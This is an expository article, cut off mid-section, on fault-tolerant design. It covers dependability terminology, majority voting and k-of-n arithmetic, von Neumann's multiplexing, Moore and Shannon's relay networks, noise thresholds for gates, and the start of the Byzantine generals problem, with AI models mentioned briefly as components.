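# Building a Trustworthy System from Untrustworthy Components

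## The idea, its terms and its origin

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that keeps systems working when some of their parts fail. Its central claim is that a system can be more dependable than its components if the designer arranges them well. Engineers have applied the idea to telephone networks, aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations. It began as a way of coping with parts that break down at random. A later, more ambitious version aims to build a trustworthy system from untrustworthy components, which may also contain design mistakes, come under attack or be of unknown quality.

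A greenhouse with three temperature sensors illustrates most of the idea. Each sensor signals whether the air is too warm, and each is wrong 100 times in 1,000. A simple circuit passes on whichever answer at least two sensors give. If the sensors err independently, all three are wrong about 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and exactly two are wrong about 27 times (three possible pairs, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The circuit is therefore wrong about 28 times in 1,000, while each sensor is still wrong 100 times.

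The benefit depends largely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose afternoon sun causes half of each sensor's errors and affects all three sensors at once. All three are then wrong together on 50 occasions in 1,000, and the system's overall error rate is about 58 in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They call the circuit that compares the answers a voter, and each complete path from input to output a channel. If the voter sticks, accurate sensors cannot correct its output.

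### Fault, error and failure

Everyday speech uses "fault", "error" and "failure" more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions, which separate them. The paper came out of a committee effort that began in 1980. It defines a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system. The analysis stops at the level where the analyst doesn't need to look inside the components, so a component can be a relay, a sensor, a program, a network link or an AI model.

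A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years before anything activates it, and many errors never cause a failure because the system overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

In the greenhouse, a corroded contact inside one sensor is a fault. On a damp day it becomes active and leaves a wrong number in the sensor's memory, which is an error. The sensor fails when it then signals "cool" although the air is warm. For the control system as a whole, however, the sensor's failure is only a fault, which gives the voter one wrong input. The other two sensors outvote it, so the fan starts and the system does not fail. A failure at one level is a fault at the level above, and fault tolerance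 means preventing that fault from causing a failure at the higher level.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail because the specification was wrong. Three sensors that share a badly chosen temperature threshold will agree and still ruin the tomatoes. How a component fails matters as well as how often. A component that stops sending values is fairly easy to work around, and one that keeps producing plausible wrong values is harder. The hardest to handle is one that behaves arbitrarily and sends different values to different recipients, which engineers call a Byzantine fault.

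### Dependability, trust and trustworthiness

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It covers five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
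- maintainability, the ability to undergo repair and modification.

They also define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which gives a test for dependability. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and can decide badly. The first specification for a new US air traffic control system, the AAS, allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as much. The project failed anyway, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

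Trust, in the same vocabulary, is accepted dependence. The greenhouse depends on a sensor to the extent that the sensor's failures affect it, and the grower trusts the sensor to the extent that they have made no provision for those failures. A grower with one sensor trusts it completely, perhaps without thinking about it, while a grower with three trusts each much less. Some of the trust has moved to the voter, which is why Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance recursive. The mechanisms that protect the system need protection themselves, for instance through several voters.

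They find trustworthiness essentially equivalent to dependability in its goals, though the emphasis differs. In the US National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a committee of computer scientists and industry engineers described a trustworthy system as one that does what people expect, and nothing else, despite disruption, operator mistakes and hostile attack. The system must also give people grounds to believe that it will continue to do so. The committee's chair, Fred Schneider (2007), later repeated this condition in a draft textbook, asking for "some compelling basis to believe" in the system's good behaviour. Trustworthiness is then dependability together with resistance to attack and, for AI models, any other properties the user relies on.

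### Kinds of fault, and what helps against each

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight two-way distinctions, and consider 31 of the 256 resulting combinations likely. Three of the distinctions matter most in choosing a defence. A transient fault passes, while a permanent one stays until somebody repairs it. A physical fault affects hardware, whereas a design fault is a mistake people made while developing the hardware or software. A malicious fault, unlike an accidental one, is caused by somebody who meant harm. A fault can be both physical and malicious, as when an attacker warms a memory chip with a hairdryer to provoke errors that open a security hole.

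Design faults are either solid or elusive. A solid fault appears whenever the same input recurs, while an elusive one appears only under a rare combination of load, timing and stored data, so a second attempt with the same input may well succeed. Elusive faults therefore behave much like transient hardware faults, and the same remedy often works on both.

The remedies are forms of redundancy. Structural redundancy means extra copies of a component, running together or held in reserve. Temporal redundancy means spare time to repeat, resend or roll back work. Diversity, or version redundancy, means doing the same job with differently designed components, so they are less likely to fail together.

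| Fault class | Example | Redundancy that can help | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, physical, transient | Radiation flips a bit in memory | Temporal; structural | A disturbance that outlasts the repeats or hits every copy |
| Accidental, physical, permanent | A wire breaks | Structural, with identical copies | A shared cause, such as one power supply |
| Accidental, design, elusive | A program fails under a rare load | Temporal: roll back and run again | The same conditions returning |
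| Accidental, design, solid | A program contains a wrong formula | Diversity | Separate designers making the same mistake |
| Malicious, from outside | An intruder exploits a software flaw | Diversity; data split up and dispersed over several sites | A flaw common to all the versions |
| Malicious, built in | A developer hides a logic bomb | Diversity, with checks on the program's sequence of steps | The same culprit, or the same tool, behind every version |

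A table like this can mislead if taken as a guarantee, because designers protect only against the faults they expect. The usual measure of this protection is coverage, the probability that when a failure occurs, the system detects it and handles it correctly. Avižienis and colleagues trace poor coverage either to mistakes in the protective mechanism itself or to faults in service that differ from the ones the designer assumed. The sun on the greenhouse sensors is an example of the second, because the designer assumed the errors would be independent when they were related.

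### From relays to networks

The advice to check a computation by duplicating it is older than electronics. *Trust in Cyberspace* quotes Dionysius Lardner, who recommended in 1834 that "separate and independent computers" (then people) repeat the same computation. Lardner added that the check is more decisive if they use different methods, so his advice already included both structural redundancy and diversity.

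The theory begins with *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, five lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published in 1956. His "organisms" were networks of idealised relays or nerve cells, each with an output that was either on or off and had some probability of being wrong. Von Neumann treated error as an essential part of the process, as important to the design as the intended logic, whereas earlier logic had treated it as an outside accident. He obtained reliability by taking majority votes and by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines. He called his treatment of error unsatisfactory and ad hoc, and hoped for a thermodynamic theory of error like the one Leo Szilard and Claude Shannon had given for information.

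Voting of this sort hides faults without removing them, so a greenhouse with one failed sensor seems healthy until a second one fails. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined fault hiding with practical techniques for detecting, diagnosing and recovering from faults, and the combination became known as the fault-tolerant system. Running several copies of a program does not protect against its bugs, because every copy has the same ones. In 1972 William Elmendorf proposed "fault-tolerant programming", in which separate teams write different programs for the same task, and railway and aviation engineers later used the approach in control systems. It is expensive, and experiments in the 1980s cast doubt on whether separate teams make mistakes independently.

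Researchers were slower to consider attackers. Specialists in dependability had worked mainly on accidents, and specialists in security mainly on secrecy. The dependability group around Laprie did not add deliberate, malicious faults to its classification until its 1992 reference book. By then systems had changed too. In *Q&A* (1999), an interview in the trade paper Washington Technology, Schneider recalled that in the 1960s and 1970s it was reasonable to think of components that trusted each other, since a single time-shared processor obviously trusts itself. He said the model for the coming decade was a large number of "interacting, mutually distrustful components". He also dismissed absolute security as unaffordable and probably unnecessary; a system needs a level of trustworthiness that suits its use.

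### "Trustworthy Systems from Untrustworthy Components"

That is the title of the fifth chapter of the National Research Council report, which Schneider's committee wrote at the request of two US defence agencies. The committee considered large networked systems, whose builders bought most components off the shelf to save money. The builders did not control those components or have detailed information about them, so waiting for better ones was not practical. The committee saw the challenge as building a system more trustworthy than its best component, and remarked that it is easy to build one less trustworthy than its worst.

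The committee used the term "trustworthiness amplifiers" for designs that build a trustworthy system from untrustworthy components. It compared them to laminated beams: two beams that each support 200 pounds can support more than 400 when laminated together. Encrypting a message twice with different keys can also make it harder to break than either encryption alone, though not always. The committee's main proposal, drawn from such cases, was that trustworthiness should come mainly from a system's structure and less from its individual parts.

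The committee considered two ways to build a trustworthy system from untrustworthy components. The first is replication with diversity. Identical copies protect well against random breakdowns but not against attackers, because someone who has broken into one server will try the same method on the next. An attack that succeeds against one version of UNIX is more likely to work on another version of UNIX than on Windows NT. Each additional copy of a database also gives attackers another place to steal the data from. The second way is to monitor the system, detect trouble and respond. Hardware failure detectors are unlikely to become less effective over time, but intrusion detectors will, because attackers keep devising new methods.

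The committee also compared two existing networks. The American telephone network relied on a few hundred highly reliable switches to carry the whole country's long-distance traffic, each out of service for only a few minutes a year. The Internet relied on thousands of somewhat less reliable routers, run by many organisations with no central control, and left the computers at either end to recover from any losses. A single computer on the Internet was less often available than a telephone, yet the network as a whole stayed up. The telephone network was vulnerable because its switches were so alike, and in January 1990 one programming error in AT&T's switching software caused a nine-hour outage that blocked an estimated 5 million calls. The Internet was only partly better in this respect, since most of its routers came from Cisco.

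The chapter offers little evidence. Its comparison rests on two networks, and the committee conceded that too little was known even to describe specific research problems in detail. The findings are largely questions about how to add diversity to a set of copies, how to combine diverse answers so that corrupted ones are excluded, and how to measure whether two products share the same weaknesses.

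### Kharchenko's template

Vyacheslav Kharchenko, a computer engineer at the National Aerospace University in Kharkiv, noticed that von Neumann's title and its successors all have the same grammar. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko (2024), in *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components*, write it as a formula with six places, which they call von Neumann's paradigm (VNP):

VNP = ⟨ Proc, CharS, Syst, from, CharC, Comp ⟩

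Proc is a process, such as synthesis or development. CharS is the property wanted of the system, and Syst is the kind of system. CharC is the property of the components, usually the opposite of CharS, and Comp is the kind of component. With the terms from the 1950s filled in, the phrase is "synthesis of reliable devices from unreliable relays". The general pattern is "a system with property X from components that lack X".

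Kharchenko and Odarushchenko count seven stages from the 1950s to the 2020s, with AI as the seventh. Kharchenko, Sklyar and Odaruschenko (2007), in *Dependable Computing Systems in Support of Transformation of the Force Information Infrastructure*, had already worded the earlier ones. The two papers together give this sequence:

| | Period | Wording | Principal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950s | Reliable devices from unreliable relays | Extra copies, without checking or repair |
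| 2 | 1960s–1970s | Fault-tolerant devices and systems from unreliable hardware | Copies, repetition and coding, with diagnosis and reconfiguration |
| 3 | 1980s–1990s | Fault-tolerant systems from unreliable software and hardware | Diverse versions |
| 4 | 1980s–1990s | Reliable and secure systems from unreliable and insecure components | Diverse versions |
| 5 | Around 2000 | Dependable systems from undependable components, such as web services | Diversity in products and in development processes |
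| 6 | 2000s–2010s | Dependable infrastructures from undependable systems | Diversity and reconfiguration of whole systems |
| 7 | 2020s | Trustworthy AI systems from untrustworthy AI components | Diverse models, with copies and reconfiguration |

The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. In the 2007 paper the fourth wording runs alongside the third, and the sixth is a sub-stage of the fifth. But the direction is clear enough. The components grow from relays into whole systems, and the property X expands from reliability into something much broader. Other variants follow the same pattern, including a "Dependable Internet of Undependable Things".

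The template is useful because a designer who uses it has to name X. But the sentence is grammatical for any X, including properties that no arrangement of parts will supply. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko recognise this and exclude explainability, for example, arguing that redundancy can make a system harder to explain. They also often soften "untrustworthy" to "not enough trustworthy", and Kharchenko (2025), in *Conceptual Fundamentals of Dependable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, does the same with "dependable". The softer wording is a considerable concession, because a component that is not trustworthy enough still has some merit to build on, while one that is simply untrustworthy may have no identifiable merit.

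### Unreliable and untrustworthy

The missing property means something different in the last row of that table than in the first. An unreliable component fails at some rate, which somebody has measured or could estimate. An untrustworthy component is one whose behaviour nobody has a justified belief about. A component can be either one without being the other. The greenhouse sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, but the grower knows this and can plan around it. A chip from an unknown supplier may have passed a million tests without a mistake, but if its designer has hidden a logic bomb in it that goes off on a certain date, those tests are no evidence of how the chip will behave on that date.

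Introducing an issue of the *Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest* on trustworthy computing, Lee observes that a system can be trusted without being trustworthy. People rely on such a system without evidence that it works correctly, and its failure would do damage they could not detect. Lee thinks most computing systems in use are like this.

This difference determines which calculations are valid. The figure of 28 wrong answers in 1,000 assumed that each sensor had an error rate of 0.1 and that the three sensors failed independently, and both assumptions need evidence. For an untrustworthy component, there is no error rate to use in the calculation. Independence is also doubtful, because a single attacker or hidden flaw can reach every copy. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that there was no widely accepted basis in probability theory for evaluating security against intentional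 faults. We cannot use this calculation to tell whether more copies of such a component would help.

A designer who assumes the worst and treats every suspect component as Byzantine does not need to know how a component will misbehave. The designer must still assume some limit on how many components misbehave at once, and that assumption also needs evidence. The precaution also requires more copies and more complicated machinery, which, as Avižienis and colleagues warn, can make the whole system less dependable.

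Whether a component is untrustworthy depends on what people know about it and where they use it. A sensor with a measured error rate of 10 percent between 0 and 40 degrees is unreliable in that range, but untrustworthy at 60 degrees, where nobody has tested it.

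## Choose the number of copies and the voting rule

A designer who adds copies of a component has to decide how many to install (n) and how many must agree before the system acts (k). Engineers call this a "k-of-n" arrangement. The greenhouse circuit that follows any two of its three sensors is two-of-three. The arithmetic in this section assumes that components fail independently. Correlated failures, which a later section covers, can undo most of the gain from the extra copies.

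### Series, parallel and two-of-three

Suppose each of n components fails independently with probability p. A series system needs every component to work, so it fails with probability 1−(1−p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, two components in series fail about 2% of the time and ten fail 9.6% of the time. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail, which happens with probability pⁿ. With the same p, two components in parallel fail one time in 10,000, and three fail one time in a million.

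Parallel arrangements are cheap and effective where they are possible. If one of two pumps in a cellar stops, the other goes on draining it. Two thermometers are different, because when they disagree nothing in the readings shows which is wrong. A third thermometer settles the matter. Putting p in place of 0.1 in the greenhouse calculation gives the failure probability of any two-of-three system:

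P(failure) = 3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at 1% this is 0.000298, or about 3 failures in 10,000, which is 34 times better than one component. The general rule for a system that needs at least k of its n components is

P(failure) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n−k+1 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i components from n. A three-of-five system with the same components fails about once in 100,000 times.

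For small p, the two-of-three formula is close to 3p², so halving p cuts the system's error rate to about a quarter. The same vote reduced the greenhouse sensors' 10% error rate by only a factor of 3.6. Redundancy therefore helps most when the components are already reliable. For this reason, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, offer it as a supplement to two older rules, which are to use the most reliable components available and to keep the system as simple as its job allows.

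### Missed leaks and false alarms

A single failure probability hides the fact that many components can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the greenhouse has a gas heater, and each leak sensor misses 1% of leaks and raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks when there is no leak. The voting rules then compare as follows:

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Leaks missed, per 10,000 leaks | False alarms, per 10,000 checks without a leak |
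|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 100 | 200 |
| One-of-two | 1 | 396 |
| Two-of-two | 199 | 4 |
| One-of-three | 0.01 | 588 |
| Two-of-three | 3 | 12 |
| Three-of-three | 297 | 0.08 |

The one-of-two alarm misses a leak only when both sensors miss it (0.01²), but it sounds whenever either sensor gives a false alarm (1 − 0.98²). Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses a leak whenever either sensor misses it. For a given number of sensors, a stricter rule always means fewer false alarms and more missed leaks. Two-of-three voting gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer leaks than a single sensor, while each two-sensor rule improves only one of the two. However, it still misses about three times as many leaks as one-of-two.

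The right rule depends on how common leaks are and how bad each mistake is. Suppose there is a leak during one check in 1,000. Over a million checks, the one-of-two alarm misses 0.1 leaks on average and gives about 39,600 false alarms, while the two-of-three alarm misses 0.3 leaks and gives about 1,200 false alarms. One-of-two is better than two-of-three only if missing a leak is at least as bad as roughly 194,000 false alarms. Two-of-two is better than two-of-three only if missing a leak is less bad than about 40 false alarms, leaving aside the price of the third sensor. A missed leak could well be as bad as thousands of false alarms if the alarm only rings a bell, but the grower may consider false alarms more serious if they shut off the heating on a January night.

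### Long missions without repair

So far p has been fixed, but the chance that hardware has broken grows with time. Lyons and Vanderkulk studied permanent failures in computers for space and military use, where nobody could make repairs during the mission. If R is the probability that one unit is still working, a triplicated system with a perfect voter works with probability 3R² − 2R³. The triplicated system is more likely to work than a single unit only while R is above one half. When R has fallen to 0.4, the triplicated system works with probability 0.352, because at least two of its three units have probably failed.

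Engineers often assume a constant failure rate, which gives R = e^(−t/M) for a unit with mean life M. The triplicated system then works at time t with probability

R₃(t) = 3e^(−2t/M) − 2e^(−3t/M).

It falls behind a single unit at t = M ln 2, or about 0.69M. Its mean life is the area under this curve, 3M/2 − 2M/3 = 5M/6, so on average it fails sooner than one unit alone. The same figure follows without calculus. With three units running, the first failure comes after M/3 on average. One of the remaining two fails after a further M/2, and the voter no longer has a working majority. For units with a mean life of 10,000 hours, the probabilities of failure are:

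| Length of mission | One unit | Three units with a perfect voter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 39% | 34% |
| 10,000 hours | 63% | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 86% | 95% |

Mean life is a poor guide to choosing the number of copies. A designer who relied on it would reject triplication for a 100-hour flight, even though triplication makes failure 34 times less likely on that flight.

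For longer missions, Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing the computer into modules, triplicating each one and putting voters between them. Triplication works well on a module because each module is much more reliable than the whole computer. They wanted a 95% chance of surviving a mission as long as the computer's mean life. A single computer has a 37% chance of surviving that long, and three whole computers with a voter have a 31% chance. Dividing the computer into 60 triplicated modules raises the chance to 95% if the voters are perfect.

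Real voters fail too, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated them along with the modules. The failure of one voter then does no more harm than the failure of the module it feeds. If the voting circuitry for each module works with probability 0.999, a 95% chance of success takes about 67 modules and 3.2 times the equipment of the original computer. Dividing the computer into more modules raises the chance of success to a peak of 98.8% at about 1,000 modules, beyond which the extra voters do more harm than good. At the peak, each module is about as likely to fail as the voting circuitry that feeds it, and the machine needs six times the original equipment, almost twice as much as for 95%.

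Adding voters to a design does not always make it more reliable either. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a timing generator that sends pulses to many modules. The designer can put voters at every module's input or one set at the generator's output, where each voter must be powerful enough to drive all the modules. In their example, voting at every input is more reliable only if one of these powerful voters is at least three and a half times as likely to fail as an ordinary one.

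### When the voter errs too

Lyons and Vanderkulk could assume that voters were far more reliable than the whole computer. Von Neumann made the harsher assumption that every part, including the voters, gives the wrong output with the same probability ε each time it operates. Taking a vote on the voters' outputs doesn't solve the problem, because it requires another voter that can also fail. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

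Uncorrected, small errors accumulate until the output is useless. Von Neumann's example was a memory element that stores a signal by passing it round a loop. Each pass flips the signal with probability ε, so the signal is still right after s passes with probability ½ + ½(1−2ε)ˢ. If ε is 0.5%, this probability is 68% after 100 passes and keeps falling towards 50%. Von Neumann called the result irrelevance, because an output that is right half the time carries no information about the input.

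To see whether voting can stop this, suppose three lines should all carry the same value and each is wrong with probability η. Most of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as before. The voter's output is wrong if most of its inputs are wrong and it works properly, or if most are right and it errs. Adding the two cases gives

f(η) = ε + (1−2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

In a large network the output of one vote feeds the next, so what matters is where the error rate ends up after applying f many times. It can stay constant only where f(η) = η. One solution is always η = ½, which is irrelevance. The other two are

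η = ½ (1 ± √((1−6ε)/(1−2ε))),

and these are real and distinct from ½ only if ε is below 1/6. With voters that err 8% of the time, lines that start 30% wrong go to 26%, 22% and 19% after three rounds of voting and eventually settle at 10.7%. With voters that err 20% of the time, even lines that start only 10% wrong get worse, going to 22%, 27% and 31% and then on towards 50%.

Voting can therefore hold the error rate steady in a network of any depth, but it can't reduce it below ε, because the last component's own mistakes go straight to the output. The error rate is also high when voters are only just under the 1/6 threshold. If they err 16% of the time, it settles at 38%.

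The calculation also leaves out the computing. A vote needs three lines that should agree, whereas a gate that computes something takes inputs that may properly differ, and one wrong input can then make its output wrong. Von Neumann bounded the error after such a step by ε + 3η. His rigorous construction triplicates each stage, votes on the results and then computes, so the error rate stays under control if some η satisfies

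ε + 3f(η) ≤ η.

This has a useful solution only if ε is below 0.73%. At that limit, the lines are wrong up to 6% of the time. Keeping line errors to 2% requires components that err at most 0.41% of the time. The 0.73% limit is specific to this construction, and von Neumann noted that repeating the vote at each stage would raise it. He considered the 1/6 limit essential, because beyond it even the most favourable vote makes things worse.

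The construction needs far too many components to be practical. Each additional step between input and output roughly triples the number, so a calculation 160 steps deep needs about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶, times as many components. Von Neumann put this somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. Shannon considered this growth a more serious fault than the floor on the error rate, and thought the scheme "only of logical importance". He described the growth as exponential in the number of components, though in von Neumann's calculation the exponent is the number of steps in the longest chain.

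### Multiplexing

Von Neumann's second method, multiplexing, gets below the floor by replacing each line with a bundle of N lines and each gate with N gates working side by side. A few faulty gates then spoil only a few lines. The output is now the state of the whole bundle, which means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

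Computing with bundles still degrades them. Suppose a two-of-three vote takes bundles of five lines, with four lines on in two of the bundles and none on in the third. The output should be on, but if the off lines in the first two bundles are in different positions, only three of the five output lines are on. The share of wrong lines has risen from one fifth to two fifths. Von Neumann therefore followed each computing stage, which he called the executive organ, with a restoring organ that pushes the bundle back towards all-on or all-off. The simplest restoring organ splits every line into three, shuffles the copies and feeds them in threes to majority gates. If a fraction α of the lines are on and the gates are perfect, a fraction 3α² − 2α³ are on afterwards, so 21% becomes about 11%. The copies are shuffled because the three copies of one line always agree, so voting on them together would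 correct nothing.

Von Neumann used NAND gates for his full calculation. A NAND gate's output is off only when both inputs are on, and any logical function can be built from these gates. Two layers of them also make a restoring organ. The first layer inverts the signal and the second inverts it back. Together they turn α into 2α² − α⁴ if the gates are perfect.

The worst inputs the rules allow for a "no" output are two bundles, each with 93% of its lines on. With gates that err 0.5% of the time, by von Neumann's formulas, the executive organ leaves about 13.9% of its output lines on, which would count as a malfunction because it is over the 7% limit. The restoring organ brings this down to 5.2% on average. Chance variation could still push it back over the limit, but this risk shrinks quickly in larger bundles. The gap between 5.2% and 7% is about two standard deviations in a bundle of 1,000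 lines and about six in a bundle of 10,000.

Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures at Stanford in 2010, found that one of the printed formulas was wrong and recalculated the resulting table. The corrections are small for this purpose:

| Lines in a bundle | Probability of malfunction, von Neumann | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
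| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, that should run for 8 hours between errors. The tubes operate 1.4 × 10¹³ times in 8 hours, so the probability that an operation fails must be at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. Increasing the bundles by a quarter, to 17,500 lines, would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. Each gate becomes one executive layer and two restoring layers, so the number of gates is multiplied by three times the bundle size, and 2,500 tubes become about 105 million. Von Neumann judged this much redundancy impractical with the technology of 1952 but not unreasonable for nerve cells.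 For a brain that makes one serious error in 10,000 years, he estimated bundles of 28,000 lines. Relaxing the target to one error in six months reduced them only to 23,000.

Multiplexing has no single voting point, but a user who wants one answer on one wire must eventually reduce the bundle to a single output. If an ordinary gate does that, the answer is again subject to the gate's error rate ε. Multiplexing works best when the final output can be spread over many parts, as when many muscle fibres pull together.

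Von Neumann assumed that every gate has the same error probability at all times, but he called this unrealistic. He also admitted that he had "carefully sidestepped" the question of how to shuffle the lines. Without a good shuffle, a machine with feedback can send an error back to the gate that made it and preserve it indefinitely. The details of the shuffle can also affect the calculated reliability. PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for a program that analyses probabilistic models, corrected an earlier analysis that had picked lines at random with replacement, so that it could use one line twice and another not at all. The difference in reliability between the two methods was larger for bundles of 20 lines than for bundles of 40.

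### Moore and Shannon's relays

In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) obtained better results by starting from a different component, the relay. A relay is a switch whose contact should close when current flows through its coil and stay open otherwise. Like the leak sensor, it can be wrong in two ways, by failing to close or by closing when it shouldn't. Moore and Shannon replaced each relay with a network of relays whose coils all receive the same signal, and the wiring of the contacts takes the place of a voter.

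*Brick-wall lattice paths and applications*, which appeared in 2018, describes the mathematics. Each contact is closed with probability p, independently of the others, and the whole network is closed with a probability h(p), which mathematicians call its reliability polynomial. Two contacts in series give p², which reduces unwanted closings but makes failures to close more common. Two in parallel give 1 − (1−p)², with the opposite effect. Connecting two series pairs in parallel uses four relays and gives

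h(p) = 1 − (1−p²)² = 2p² − p⁴.

This is the same formula as for von Neumann's NAND restoring organ. If each relay wrongly closes 2% of the time and fails to close 1% of the time, the network wrongly closes 0.08% of the time and fails to close 0.04% of the time. Two-of-three voting on the leak sensors, which had the same error rates, gave 0.12% and 0.03%, but it needed a voter.

Four relays in this pattern help only if p is below 0.618 when the switch should be open and above it when it should be closed. For other relays, the designer can choose another pattern. For example, very poor relays might close 55% of the time when they should and 30% of the time when they shouldn't. Two parallel pairs connected in series give h(p) = (1−(1−p)²)², which has its dividing line at 0.382. This network closes 64% of the time when it should and 26% of the time when it shouldn't. The designer can then replace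 every relay in it with a copy of the whole network, and repeat. After five levels, the network has 1,024 relays. It fails to close 0.16% of the time when it should close, and it closes 1.5% of the time when it shouldn't. *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks*, published in 2019, credits Moore and Shannon with introducing this technique of composition.

So there is no threshold like 1/6 for relays. *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* states that the method works even with "absolutely random switching devices" and needs far less redundancy than von Neumann's. The first claim holds only if the relay responds at least slightly to its coil. A relay that closes equally often whether or not current flows through its coil gives the same h(p) in both cases, so no network can extract a signal from it. The comparison with von Neumann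 somewhat overstates the relays' advantage, because Moore and Shannon's model leaves out faults in the wiring and in the signal to the coils, while every gate in von Neumann's model could fail.

### The exact limits for gates

Von Neumann's figures of 0.73% and 1.07% (the most that his multiplexed NAND gates could tolerate) were limits of his methods. Mathematicians later asked how much noise any design could tolerate. They settled the question mainly for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, credits Hajek and Weller with proving that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas built from three-input gates. Evans and Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number k of inputs:

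β = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)).

The limit for gates with two inputs, the most common kind, took longer to find. Evans and Pippenger showed that NAND gates can reliably compute any function if each errs with a probability below (3−√7)/4, or about 8.86%. Unger then proved that no other choice of two-input gates tolerates a higher error rate. The proof tracks how much one input bit influences the signal as it passes through the gates. At or above the limit, this influence shrinks with depth, although a single gate can sometimes increase it. A formula that depends on many input bits must be deep, so at least one of them ends up with almost no influence on the output.

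For general circuits, where one gate can feed several others, the exact noise limit is still unknown. Formulas are a kind of circuit, so circuits can tolerate at least as much noise as formulas can. Evans and Schulman also proved that a circuit of k-input gates can compute reliably only if the noise is below ½ − 1/(2√k). Yang (2024) describes this as the tightest known condition of its kind in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*.

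| Inputs per gate | Reliable computation possible below | Impossible for any circuit at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

"Reliable" here means only that the probability of a wrong final output stays below one half by some fixed margin, however large the computation. The middle column also assumes that all gates err independently with the same fixed probability, an assumption von Neumann had already called unrealistic. In the table, gates with more inputs tolerate more noise, but a larger gate may well err more often.

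Giving a component a way to signal an error can also raise the noise limit. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) studies two-input gates with three possible outputs, one of which marks an error. These gates can compute reliably with noise up to 1/6, nearly twice the limit for ordinary two-input gates.

In theory, building a reliable circuit from noisy gates takes a moderate number of extra gates. Gacs and Reif (1988) summarise von Neumann's result as requiring on the order of n log n noisy gates to match a circuit of n perfect ones. They add that stored information decays unless the system actively maintains it, so a reliable computer made of unreliable parts must do a great deal of work in parallel. Pippenger (1988) showed in *Reliable Computation by Formulas* that noise can also slow computation, because some functions require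 a significantly deeper formula when the gates are noisy than when they are perfect.

### Copies that may lie

These results all treat errors as random. For Byzantine components, designers instead assume that at most f copies are faulty and work out how many copies they need in total.

If the voter is trusted, the system needs 2f+1 copies to mask f faulty ones. The faulty copies may all give the same wrong answer, so it takes f+1 correct copies to outvote them. Three copies can therefore mask one fault, and five can mask two. If faulty copies can fail only by not answering, f+1 copies are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

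Majority voting works only if the correct copies all start from the same input. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, pointed out that this is hard to guarantee. Suppose three working greenhouse controllers read one failing sensor, which puts out a voltage halfway between "warm" and "cool". One controller may read it as warm and another as cool, even if all three use the same wire. Controllers can also disagree about a working source if they read it while its value is changing, such as a clock as it advances.

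The controllers must therefore compare what they received and agree on a value. Lamport and colleagues describe the problem as one of a commanding general who sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

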